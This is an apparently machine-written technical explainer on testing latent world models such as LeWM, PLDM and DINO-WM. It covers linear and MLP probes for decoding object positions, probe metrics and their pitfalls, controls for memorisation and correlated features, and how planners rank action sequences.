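# Testing latent world models by decoding object positions and ranking action sequences

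## What is a latent world model, and what are the two tests for?

A latent world model is a pair of neural networks that predicts how a scene will change when a robot or simulated agent acts in it. The encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent. The predictor computes how a given action changes that list, so the model doesn't have to generate the next image. A planning program can then try thousands of action sequences in the model before the agent moves. Researchers train these models on recordings of images and actions, without rewards or task labels. One trained model can be used for many goals, each given as a picture of the desired end state.

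Most current latent world models follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 and which trains a model to predict the latent of the next image rather than its pixels. Developers usually judge such a model by having a planner use it to choose actions and counting how often the agent reaches the goal. Two other tests examine the model itself, and both depend on how it works internally.

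### Encoder, predictor and rollout

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a compact example, LeWM, with about 15 million parameters. Its encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 colour values, and outputs 192 numbers. With o_t for the image at time t, a_t for the action and a hat for anything predicted, the two networks are:

z_t = enc(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

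One "action" here is a block of five consecutive commands to the agent, so a short chain of predictions covers more time. On some tasks the predictor also receives earlier latents, because a still image does not show how fast anything is moving. A predictor needs two frames to infer velocity and three to infer acceleration, as Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*

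To look further ahead, the program encodes the current image once, predicts the latent after the first block of actions, uses that prediction as the input for the second block, and continues for H blocks. This is called a rollout, and no new image corrects it along the way. Terver and colleagues derive a limit on the error for a predictor that receives only the latest latent. Suppose one step from a true latent is wrong by at most δ, and the predictor enlarges the difference between two input latents by at most a factor of Λ. After H steps, the error is at most δ(Λ^H − 1)/(Λ − 1). For five steps, this limit is about 13δ when Λ = 1.5 and falls to 5δ as Λ approaches 1.

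### Planning towards a goal image

The planner starts from two images, the current view and the goal, and the encoder turns both into latents. For any candidate, meaning one possible action sequence, the predictor rolls the current latent forward to ẑ_H. The planning score is the squared distance between that final latent and the goal's latent z_g:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

A lower value is better. The formula scores only the end of the rollout, so a candidate can take a detour without penalty. It does not refer to objects or to distances in metres. A candidate's true cost is how far from the goal it would actually end, which is unavailable to the planner until the agent has acted.

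Trying every candidate is impossible. In LeWM's setup for Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block across a plane, a candidate consists of five blocks of five actions with two numbers each, 50 numbers in all. The usual search is the cross-entropy method (CEM). One round, with the settings of Maes and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. The planner draws 300 candidates from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. In the first round the mean is zero and the variance one, so these are random movements.
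2. The predictor rolls the current latent forward under each candidate, and the planner computes the 300 planning scores.
3. The planner keeps the 30 candidates with the lowest scores, the elites, and discards the rest.
4. It resets the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those of the elites, so that the next round samples near them.

The planner repeats this for up to 30 rounds on Push-T, scoring up to 9,000 candidates, and for up to 10 rounds on LeWM's other tasks. The final mean becomes the plan. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that this mean is never scored. CEM can also settle around a plan that is decent but not the best.

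When replanning, the agent executes the first part of the plan, and the encoder computes a new latent from a new camera image. CEM starts again from that latent, so errors in the old rollout don't carry over. How often the agent replans varies considerably between evaluations. In LeWM's evaluation, the agent executes all 25 steps of a plan before the next search, so a 50-step episode contains at most two searches. Terver and colleagues plan only once per 30-step episode on several tasks, while Zhang and Li also ran those tasks with a new search every five steps.

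### Collapse and SIGReg

The basic training loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target latents, ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖². If the encoder and predictor are trained together, they can reduce this loss to zero by both always outputting the same vector, whatever the image. Every candidate action sequence then has a planning score of zero, so the planner can't choose between them. This failure is called collapse. In practice, nearly identical latents are enough to make the model useless.

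LeWM prevents it with SIGReg, the Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regulariser, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. SIGReg adds a penalty unless the latents of a training batch spread out like a standard Gaussian cloud in all 192 dimensions. Checking the shape of such a cloud directly is hard, so the method draws 1,024 random directions and projects the latents onto each. Every direction yields a plain list of numbers h_1, …, h_N, which the method compares with a bell curve through the Epps–Pulley statistic:

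T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σ e^(i·t·h_n)

The function φ identifies the distribution of the values in the list, e^(−t²/2) does the same for the standard Gaussian, and w(t) is a weight that shrinks as t grows. In a collapsed batch all the h_n are equal, so φ has size 1 at every t, while the Gaussian's value has dropped to 0.14 by t = 2. This mismatch makes T large, so the constant solution no longer has a low loss. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies testing one direction at a time, because it shows that a cloud of points is Gaussian if every one-dimensional projection of it is Gaussian.

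The full loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the average of T over the directions, with λ = 0.1. Maes and colleagues note as a limitation that a scene with a single moving dot varies in only two ways, so its latents fit a 192-dimensional Gaussian poorly.

### Four models

LeWM trains its encoder and predictor jointly from pixels, using only those two loss terms. The encoder and predictor are both transformers. The encoder processes the image as a grid of patches, then condenses it into the single 192-number latent.

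*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), which also trains both networks together. PLDM guards against collapse with several penalties. One applies when a latent coordinate varies too little across the batch, and another when two coordinates vary together. A third comes from a small extra network trained to recover the action from two consecutive latents. The original planner searches with a variant of CEM and sums the distance to the goal over all predicted steps, rather than using only the last step. Comparisons with LeWM use a somewhat different PLDM, because Maes and colleagues retuned the loss weights for their baseline and the best setting gave the action-recovery term a weight of zero.

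*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes DINOv2, a general-purpose image network already trained on more than 100 million images, and trains only a predictor on top of it. Because the encoder is frozen, the prediction targets stay fixed and the latent cannot collapse. The latent has a separate vector of 384 numbers for each of 14 × 14 image patches, or about 75,000 numbers in total, nearly 400 times as many as LeWM's. This preserves spatial detail but makes planning slow, and LeWM plans up to 48 times faster.

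JEPA-WM is the model that Terver and colleagues arrived at after comparing many design choices. For simulated tasks it uses the same kind of frozen DINOv2 patch features as DINO-WM, but it feeds the action into every layer of the predictor, whereas DINO-WM attaches the action to the patch vectors at the input. Training also includes two-step rollouts, which train the predictor to work from its own output. The latent also includes proprioception, the agent's own reading of its position and movement, which has a weight of 0.1 in the planning score. The released DINO-WM baseline that Zhang and Li examined also has a proprioception part. Terver and colleagues use the name JEPA-WM for the whole family of such models, but Zhang and Li use it only for the released model.

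### The tasks

The same few simulated tasks recur across this work. The success limits below for Push-T, Wall, PointMaze and Meta-World come from the released evaluation code, as Zhang and Li list them, and are in each simulator's own units. The limit for TwoRoom comes from Sobal and colleagues' original environment.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success | Typical training data |
|---|---|---|---|
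| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block with a round pusher until both match the goal | Combined position error of pusher and block under 20 units, block angle within 20° | About 18,500 noisy replays of expert demonstrations |
| TwoRoom | Move a dot through a door into the other room | Within 1.4 pixels, in a 64-pixel image | 10,000 episodes of a rough script that heads for the door |
| Wall | The DINO-WM version of the two-room task | Within 4.5 units | 1,920 random trajectories |
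| PointMaze | Drive a ball with inertia through a U-shaped maze by applying force | Within 0.5 units | 2,000 random trajectories |
| OGBench-Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and place it | Cube at the target position | 10,000 scripted episodes |
| Meta-World (reach-wall) | Move a robot arm's gripper to a point beyond a wall | Within 0.05 units | 12,600 episodes from learning agents on 42 tasks |

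Maes and colleagues add Reacher, in which a two-joint arm has to take up a given pose.

What evaluators can test depends partly on how they choose goals. For LeWM, they take a start frame from a recording and use the frame 25 steps later as the goal, so the recorded actions between the two frames are a sequence known to reach it. Terver and colleagues do much the same on Push-T. On PointMaze and Wall, they draw the start and goal at random from the simulator, so the episode doesn't come with a working sequence.

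### What loss and success rate leave open

Every latent world model has a prediction loss, but the size of that loss depends on the scale of the latents. If every latent is halved and the predictor is adjusted to match, the loss falls to a quarter while the ranking of candidate action sequences doesn't change. SIGReg fixes this scale in LeWM. If the latents follow the standard Gaussian, the squared distance between the latents of two unrelated images is about 384. DINO-WM inherits its scale from DINOv2, so its loss can't be meaningfully compared with LeWM's. Terver and colleagues found that encoder size matters too. On the same Meta-World task, relative differences in latent distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with a large DINOv2 encoder than with a small one.

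Predictors with equal losses can also lead a planner to choose different actions. Terver and colleagues trained two predictors on Wall that differed only in how the action entered the network. Their rollout losses were identical in training and validation, but the planner occasionally chose extremely large actions with one predictor and kept to moderate actions with the other.

The success rate can be interpreted without reference to the model, but it measures the model, the search and the replanning together. Terver and colleagues found that, with the model held fixed, the success rate was very sensitive to the planner's settings. A planner that replans often can also correct a bad choice before the episode fails. When an episode on Push-T does fail, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the latent lacked the block's position, the predictor was wrong about the push, or the search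 didn't find a good action sequence.

The two tests distinguish between some of these possibilities. In position decoding, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict object positions from the frozen latents, using images for which the simulator supplies the true positions. If the probe is accurate on new images, the latents contain the positions in a form that the probe can extract.

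The action-ranking test compares the planning score of an action sequence that leads from a start to a goal with the scores of altered or random sequences from the same start. If the model is suitable for guiding a planner, the sequence that reaches the goal should have a lower score than those that miss it.

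## How is an object's position read out of a latent space?

LeWM's training gives its 192 latent numbers no individual meaning. Rotating a Gaussian cloud of latents doesn't change its SIGReg penalty, so the x-coordinate of the Push-T block may be a mixture of dozens of these numbers. A probe has to learn to recover the coordinate from them.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to measure how well a simple classifier could separate image classes using the features in each layer of a trained network. In 2019 Anand and colleagues applied the method to encoders trained on Atari games. They took the true positions of players and other objects from the game console's memory and tested whether a linear probe could recover them. Tests of latent world models use the same method.

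### Preparing the data

1. The researchers freeze the encoder, so that training the probe can't change the latents. Otherwise the encoder could learn the positions during the test.
2. They run the encoder on recorded images and pair each latent with the simulator's state at the same moment. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, took 80,000 frames from 10,000 episodes of OGBench-Cube.
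3. They divide the recordings into training, validation and test sets and keep all frames of an episode together. Chen and colleagues assigned 7,000 episodes to training and 1,500 to each of the other sets.
4. They standardise the latents and the positions, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Both figures come from the training set alone, so that nothing about the test set leaks into the probe.
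5. They fit the probe on the training set and use the validation set to choose its settings.
6. They apply the finished probe to the test set and compare its outputs with the true positions.

The latents here come from real images. Researchers can also apply a probe to the predictor's outputs, which tests whether positions survive a rollout.

Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. If frames are assigned to the training and test sets at random, most test frames have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a flexible probe can score well by memorising. Push-T needs a stricter split because two noisy replays of the same expert demonstration follow similar paths, so both belong in the same set. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a probing study of robot policies, groups its trajectories by source demonstration. For another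 robot task, Chen and colleagues generated up to nine altered continuations of each demonstration and kept them in the same set as their source when training an image decoder on the latents.

The leak from randomly dividing frames may be small when a linear probe reads out a simple position. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) first trained and tested a linear probe for x and y on randomly divided frames. It then trained a second probe without any of the 193 trajectories used in the later control test, and the R² on those trajectories was still between 0.9975 and 0.9979. A linear probe has too few weights to memorise thousands of frames. An MLP could memorise more of them, and this result doesn't cover MLPs.

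### Fitting a linear probe or an MLP

Let Z be the table of training latents, with one row per frame and one column per latent number, and let Y be the matching table of positions. Both have their column means subtracted. The usual linear probe is ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − ZW‖² + α‖W‖²

The solution has a closed form:

W = (ZᵀZ + αI)⁻¹ZᵀY

To decode a new image, the researchers subtract the training mean from its latent, multiply the result by W and add back the mean position. W has 384 entries when it decodes a block's two coordinates from a LeWM latent.

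With α = 0, this is ordinary least squares. Molin, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* that the error on the fitted data is then zero exactly when every target is a weighted sum of the latent numbers. A linear probe therefore works well only if the latent vector moves along some direction at a steady rate as the coordinate changes.

The penalty α keeps the weights small, which matters when the latent has many numbers and the training set has few frames. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) reports strongly negative R² for some quantities when an unpenalised probe used a latent of 768 numbers. The remedy was to choose from a range of penalties using data held back from the fit. In *PhyLatent* (2026), using more frames raised the R² of a ridge probe on LeWM's Cube latents from 0.268 with 1% of the training frames (fewer than 100) to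 0.744 with all of them, with the encoder unchanged.

Standardisation (step 4) matters because ridge regression penalises large weights. A latent number that varies very little needs a large weight to have much effect on the prediction. Without standardisation, the probe may give almost no weight to a number that encodes the position accurately but varies only slightly.

An MLP probe adds at least one hidden layer:

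ŷ = W₂ g(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Here g is a simple non-linear function, and gradient descent finds the weights and offsets. The networks are small; Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), for example, used two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. If the MLP succeeds where the linear probe fails, the latent contains the position, but in a curved or entangled form.

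### Angles and image patches

A block turned by 359° looks almost the same as one turned by 1°, but the two numbers differ by 358. A probe trained to output the raw angle is penalized heavily for confusing them. Training it to output sin θ and cos θ instead avoids this problem, because both change smoothly through a full turn. The two-argument arctangent converts these outputs back into an angle, and the error is the shorter distance around the circle between the predicted and true angles. *H-JEPA* (2026) represents block orientation with two numbers.

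Whether a linear probe predicts the raw angle or its sine and cosine can change its score considerably. Suppose a latent contained only the exact values of sin θ and cos θ, and the block's angles covered the circle evenly. A linear probe for the raw angle would reach a correlation of only 0.78, because no weighted sum of a sine and a cosine can jump from 360° back to 0°. A linear probe for sin θ and cos θ would recover both perfectly.

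Averaging DINO-WM's 196 patch vectors gives the probe a compact input of 384 numbers, but the average stays the same if two patches trade places, so it preserves an object's position only to the extent that each vector encodes where its patch lies. Joining all the vectors end to end preserves the layout but gives the probe about 75,000 inputs, often more than there are training frames, so the probe relies much more on the penalty to avoid overfitting. A third option is a small attention layer that learns how much weight to give each patch, though this makes the probe more powerful.

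*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of how condensing affects the readout. Its encoder describes a scene with a few vectors called slots, which tend to specialise in different objects, and another network condenses the slots into a single vector of 192 numbers. In all three training runs, a linear probe recovered positions and the block's angle better from the joined slots than from the condensed vector.

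### MSE, correlation and R²

Papers report three measures. For one coordinate, let y_i be the true value in test frame i and ŷ_i the decoded value. Let m and m̂ be the means of the true and decoded values over N frames.

MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)²

r = Σ (ŷ_i − m̂)(y_i − m) / √(Σ (ŷ_i − m̂)² · Σ (y_i − m)²)

R² = 1 − Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)² / Σ (y_i − m)²

The mean squared error (MSE) depends on the units of the targets. If the targets were left in pixels or centimetres, its square root is a typical error in those units. If they were standardised, a probe that always guessed the mean would get an MSE of 1. Because the MSE is an average, it doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or come from a few bad frames.

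R² divides the squared error by the variance of the true positions. This removes the units, but it also makes R² depend on how far the objects moved in the test recordings. A 14-pixel error gives an R² of 0.98 if the positions have a standard deviation of 100 pixels, and 0.92 if the standard deviation is 50 pixels. R² can also be negative. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports an R² of 0.90 for a linear probe of the Push-T state on LeWM, and −6.14 for a version of LeWM trained without SIGReg.

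Pearson's r measures how closely the decoded and true values follow a straight line with positive slope. It ignores which line. A probe that doubled every coordinate and added 100 pixels would still have an r of 1. Writing s and ŝ for the standard deviations of the true and decoded values, the MSE splits into three parts:

MSE = (m̂ − m)² + (ŝ − r·s)² + (1 − r²)·s²

Error in the decoded positions comes from a wrong offset, a wrong scale, and the scatter that remains after correcting both. A high r means only that the scatter is small. R² equals r² when the offset and scale are right, and is lower otherwise.

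### Scores for LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM

Maes and colleagues probed all three models on Push-T, with these results:

| Quantity and probe | LeWM MSE | PLDM MSE | DINO-WM MSE | LeWM r | PLDM r | DINO-WM r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent location, linear | 0.052 | 0.090 | 1.888 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Agent location, MLP | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Block location, linear | 0.029 | 0.122 | 0.006 | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
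| Block location, MLP | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Block angle, linear | 0.187 | 0.446 | 0.050 | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| Block angle, MLP | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

LeWM does better than PLDM in every row, and the angle is the hardest quantity for both. The paper doesn't state how its authors split the frames, coded the angle or pooled DINO-WM's patches. The targets were probably standardised, because the linear MSE for LeWM and PLDM is always within 0.002 of 1 − r², as the formula above predicts for s = 1.

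DINO-WM's linear score for agent location doesn't fit this pattern. Its r of 0.977 is the best of the three, but its MSE of 1.888 is 36 times LeWM's and worse than guessing the mean. With this r, scatter accounts for only about 0.05 of the error, so the other 1.84 must come from a wrong offset or scale. An offset seems more likely because Maes and colleagues give a spread of ±0.5 for this error, whereas every other linear error in the table has a spread larger than the error itself. If these are spreads over test frames, the error was similar on nearly every frame, as a constant shift would cause. The latent contains the agent's position, since the MLP recovers it with an error of 0.003.

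On TwoRoom, the linear r for the agent's position is 0.996 for both LeWM and PLDM and 0.824 for DINO-WM. With an MLP, all three reach at least 0.999. On OGBench-Cube, a linear probe recovers the cube's position from every model with r of at least 0.985, but probes barely recover its yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). The best yaw score is 0.304, from DINO-WM with an MLP. Maes and colleagues suggest that compact latents encode fine rotation poorly. The images may be part of the reason, since a cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn.

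### From a score to an error in pixels

Scores this close to 1 can still leave errors that matter for the task. Push-T's position limit of 20 units (pixels in the simulator's 512-pixel frame) applies to the combined error over four coordinates, two for the pusher and two for the block. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 pixels. An R² of 0.98 then leaves a typical error of 100 × √0.02, or about 14 pixels per coordinate, and a combined error of √4 × 14, or about 28 pixels. Reducing the combined error to 20 pixels would require an R² of 0.99 for each coordinate, so an r of 0.99 isn't enough, because it corresponds to an R² of 0.98 at best.

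According to *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), the T-shaped block is 120 pixels across, its limbs are 30 pixels thick and the pusher is 30 pixels wide. A 14-pixel error is almost half the thickness of a limb, so it could put the pusher on the wrong side of an edge.

With the same assumed spread, LeWM's linear probe errors in the table amount to about 40 pixels over the four coordinates, and its MLP probe errors to about 10. The success test uses the simulator's true state, so an inaccurate probe doesn't make an episode fail. But the linear probe isn't accurate enough to reliably distinguish a solved Push-T scene from a near miss, though the MLP probe usually is.

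Errors in physical units don't require such assumptions. Chen and colleagues report that an MLP probe on LeWM's latents misses the cube's position by 1.27 cm in OGBench-Cube, where the success limit is 4 cm. When they trained LeWM on a version with a different background picture in each episode, the error rose to 10.49 cm.

### Later models and an independent reproduction

The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between models. Fast-LeWM, which Gao and Xu (2026) introduced in *Fast LeWorldModel*, predicts the latent after several actions directly instead of chaining single-step predictions. They followed LeWM's probing protocol on Push-T. For the block's angle, a linear probe has a higher MSE on Fast-LeWM (0.314) than on LeWM (0.187), but an MLP probe has a lower one (0.009 compared with 0.021). For the positions, Fast-LeWM matches or slightly improves on LeWM with both probes.

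*Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports a milder case for a model that applies the Gaussian penalty to smaller parts of the latent. A linear probe recovers the angle slightly less accurately from this model's latents than from LeWM's, but the gap closes with an MLP probe. The MLP score is better evidence of whether these latents contain the angle, because a linear score also depends on how the angle is laid out in the latent and, if the target is a single number, on the jump in that number at a full turn.

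Donninelli and Panizon trained GOLeWM three times on Push-T and probed each version, so their results also show how much a score changes when the same model is retrained. They drew 4,000 frames at random, fitted the probes on 2,800 and tested them on the other 1,200, without keeping episodes together. Their target was the raw angle. For the pusher and block positions, the linear r was at least 0.983 for the condensed vector and 0.997 for the joined slots. The angle was harder:

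| Correlation r for block angle | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed vector, linear | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| Condensed vector, MLP | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.912 |
| Joined slots, linear | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| Joined slots, MLP | 0.952 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| Best single slot, MLP | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.964 |

Retraining alone changed the condensed vector's linear score by up to 0.025, so a gap of 0.02 between two models that were each trained once is weak evidence of a real difference.

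A low probe score can mean that the probe failed to find information that the latent contains, as the last two rows of the table show. The joined slots include every number in the best single slot, so they can't contain less information about the angle, yet their MLP score is lower in every run. The MLP had 512 inputs and only 2,380 frames to learn from after Donninelli and Panizon set some aside for validation.

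Scaling probably affected some of the single-slot scores too. The linear probes used raw latents, while the MLPs used standardised ones. In run 2, the slot that covered the background had a total variance of 0.01, and the slot that followed the block had about 101. The linear probe decoded the pusher's position from the background slot with an r of 0.676, and the MLP with an r of 0.966. Some of that difference may come from the ridge penalty on a slot with such small values rather than from a nonlinear encoding.

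Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWM independently and trained it on TwoRoom. A ridge probe fitted on 80% of 4,000 frames predicted the agent's position in the rest with an R² of 0.9977. The equivalent r of 0.9988 is slightly above the 0.996 that Maes and colleagues reported. An MLP reached an R² of 0.9994. If the agent's positions cover the 224-pixel frame evenly, the linear probe's error is about 3 pixels per coordinate, well within the 16-pixel success limit in this version of TwoRoom. Singh also decoded the total action taken between two frames from their latents, with an R² of 0.929.

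These scores measure only the encoder. Singh found that an object's position became decodable within one pass through the training data, even in runs whose predictor never learned to predict well.

A difference in probing procedure can also look like a difference between models, as it did in Singh's training logs. During training, the probe's R² was between 0.992 and 0.997 for one version of the model and between 0.931 and 0.953 for another, which processed images and actions differently. When Singh probed both finished encoders with the same 4,000 frames and settings, their R² values differed by only 0.0006. The probes used during training were fitted on far fewer frames, so the ridge penalty dominated the fit.

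## When does a good probe score mislead?

Researchers usually take a high probe score as evidence that a model has learned where the objects are, but the score can be high for other reasons. Checking for each of these takes little work compared with training the model. The checks concern only what the latents contain, so even a sound probe score doesn't guarantee good planning. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, four variants of LeWM differed by less than 0.03 in probe R² but by 43 percentage points in planning success.

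### Comparing the score with simple baselines

Whether an error of 20 millimetres is impressive depends on what a much simpler method achieves. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, made this comparison before using four video encoders for planning in Meta-World. The encoders had learned from real videos, so it was unclear whether they could locate anything in simulated images. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 had learned by predicting the latents of hidden parts of a video, VideoMAEv2 by filling in missing pixels, and VideoPrism partly by matching videos to text. A linear probe on each frozen encoder gave these errors:

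| Input to the linear probe | Robot hand (mm) | Object (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the dataset mean) | 210.5 | 189.0 |
| Raw pixels | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| VideoPrism | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 11.4 | 9.8 |

For the object, every encoder improves on raw pixels, by a factor of 4.0 for VideoPrism and 8.6 for V-JEPA 2. (The paper's text gives 1.6 to 4.0, which doesn't match its table.) The hand is much easier to locate. If the errors are root-mean-square distances, a linear probe on raw pixels has an R² of 1 − (33.6/210.5)², or 0.97, for the hand and 0.80 for the object. An R² of 0.97 for a large, clearly visible arm would therefore be weak evidence that an encoder is good.

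The table lacks a randomly initialised encoder, the same network with untrained weights. Such a network already divides the image into patches and mixes their values nonlinearly, which may help a linear probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies of language models in which even random features contained much decodable information. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) treats the random network as the practical floor for probing. If a random version of V-JEPA 2 had a 15 mm error for the object, most of the improvement over raw pixels would come from the architecture, and training would account for only the last 5 mm.

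A high R² doesn't show how much of the latents' variance reflects position. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe can succeed whether position is one of the main directions in which the latents vary or a direction with little variance that the probe amplifies with large weights. The paper therefore measures how much of the variance lies along the true factors of a scene, and finds far more in trained encoders than in their random versions.

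Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead express each decoding error as a percentage of a control probe's error. They train the control on the true state but randomly shuffle its target labels, so it can do little better than predict the mean. For each environment and quantity, they use the same control for all models, which makes the percentages comparable. But the control never receives any latents, so it can't show whether a probe has memorised them.

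### When the probe does the work

A high score can mislead when the probe has high capacity, meaning that it can fit a wide range of functions. The camera image usually shows the object, so a large enough network could find the position from the pixels alone, or from any latent that preserves the image. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between a latent and a quantity, which counts information present in any form. A high score from such a probe shows that the encoder hasn't discarded the position, but not that training has made it easier to extract.

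Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They worked with language models and probes that labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on. In their control task, each distinct word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

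selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective than MLPs at similar accuracy on the real task. Probes on features from ELMo, an early trained language model, were about as accurate as probes on features from a random baseline, but much more selective.

For object positions, R² can replace accuracy, but the shuffling needs care because positions change smoothly over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, swaps whole label trajectories between sequences. Its control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where chance is 0.5, while the real probes were almost perfect. The equivalent for robot recordings is to pair the latents from one episode with the positions from another.

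In language data, the same words recur in the test set, so a probe that has memorised their labels can score well on this control. Camera images rarely recur exactly, so when robot data is split by episode, even a very flexible probe should have a control R² of about zero or less. If frames are divided at random instead, near-duplicates of training frames can end up in the test set and raise the control score. A high control score on robot test data is therefore mainly a sign of leakage, while the score on training data shows how much the probe can memorise.

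Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise selectivity because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control task gives it a single label. The ideal model for the control task is a pure memoriser, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the latents contain the answer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the latents as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right given these objections.

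Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that a readout with too much freedom can corrupt what it is supposed to measure. Their method, PhyIP, fits a single linear map to a model's frozen activations, uses the same map at every time step, and tests it on simulations whose conditions differ from the training data. They compared it with more flexible probes and with fine-tuning, which continues to train the model itself on the target quantity. The targets below are the total internal energy of a simulated supernova and the gravitational force on an orbiting planet:

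| Readout | Supernova, mean error | Orbits, mean error | Orbits, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, frozen model (PhyIP) | 140.4% | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Separate linear map per time step, frozen model | 93.2% | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| MLP, frozen model | 125.5% | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 65.0% | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 18.3% | 81.5% | 0.05 |

None of the models had learned to predict the supernova well, and the linear probe's error reflects that. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the error to 18.3% because the network learned the energy during the test. On the orbits, by contrast, the pretrained model encoded the force, but fine-tuning it on data with only one value for the star's mass made the planet's speed and distance from the star harder to decode.

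This is strong evidence against fine-tuning a model to find out what it represents, but much weaker evidence against MLP probes, which Internò and colleagues also class as invasive. An MLP probe on frozen activations doesn't change them, and its errors here are close to those of the single linear map. The separate linear maps gained more from their extra freedom than the MLP did, so whether a probe is linear doesn't determine how much capacity it has.

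Internò and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work on good models. For a probe that decodes the change in a physical quantity, they derive this bound:

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

Here ε is the model's prediction error, K measures how sharply the quantity curves as a function of the physical state x, and Δt is the time step. A position is one of the coordinates of x, so K is zero and the middle term disappears. The bound implies that a model with accurate predictions has a low probe error. But a low probe error doesn't imply accurate predictions, since Singh could decode positions in the runs where the predictor never learned to predict well. The derivation also assumes that the model adds its predicted change directly to the physical state, whereas LeWM predicts a new latent.

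The main argument against relying on linear probes is that the model's predictor is itself a nonlinear network, so it may be able to use a position that a linear probe misses. Internò and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly on positions encoded this way. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives an example from TwoRoom, where adding a training target to the model made the linear probe's score worse and the MLP probe's score better, the same pattern as for the block's angle in Fast-LeWM. The probes had 50,000 latents to learn from, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result.

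An MLP probe can also fail to recover a quantity. On OGBench-Cube, Maes and colleagues found that replacing a linear probe with an MLP reduced PLDM's error for the cube's position from 0.031 to 0.003, but reduced its error for the arm's joint positions only from 0.372 to 0.340. The latents encoded the cube's position nonlinearly, whereas much of the joint information was either absent or in a form neither probe could decode. Reporting results from both probes, with the same settings for every model, is more informative than reporting only one.

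### When the object follows the arm

In recordings of a robot moving objects, the arm is often close to the object it is moving or about to move. A probe could therefore guess the object's position well from a latent that encoded only the arm. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this effect with latents that lack the target feature. A probe still beat the 50% chance level when the latents contained a correlated feature, and its accuracy rose with the correlation.

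Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, correct for this. Their system adds a second network to a latent world model. It proposes intermediate goals, and the planner searches for actions that lead to each one. To find out why some world models worked better in this system than others, they measured what the latents contain about objects beyond what the agent's position explains:

1. They predict the object's state y from the agent's position a alone, using least squares with quadratic terms. Call this prediction q(a).
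2. They subtract it from the true state, which leaves the residual r = y − q(a).
3. They fit a ridge probe from the latent to r and compute its R² on held-out episodes.

Suppose the arm's position explains 90% of the variance in the object's position. A latent that encodes the arm's position but not the object's could then reach an ordinary R² of 0.90. A latent with an ordinary R² of 0.95 would explain only half of the remaining variance, so its corrected R² would be 0.5.

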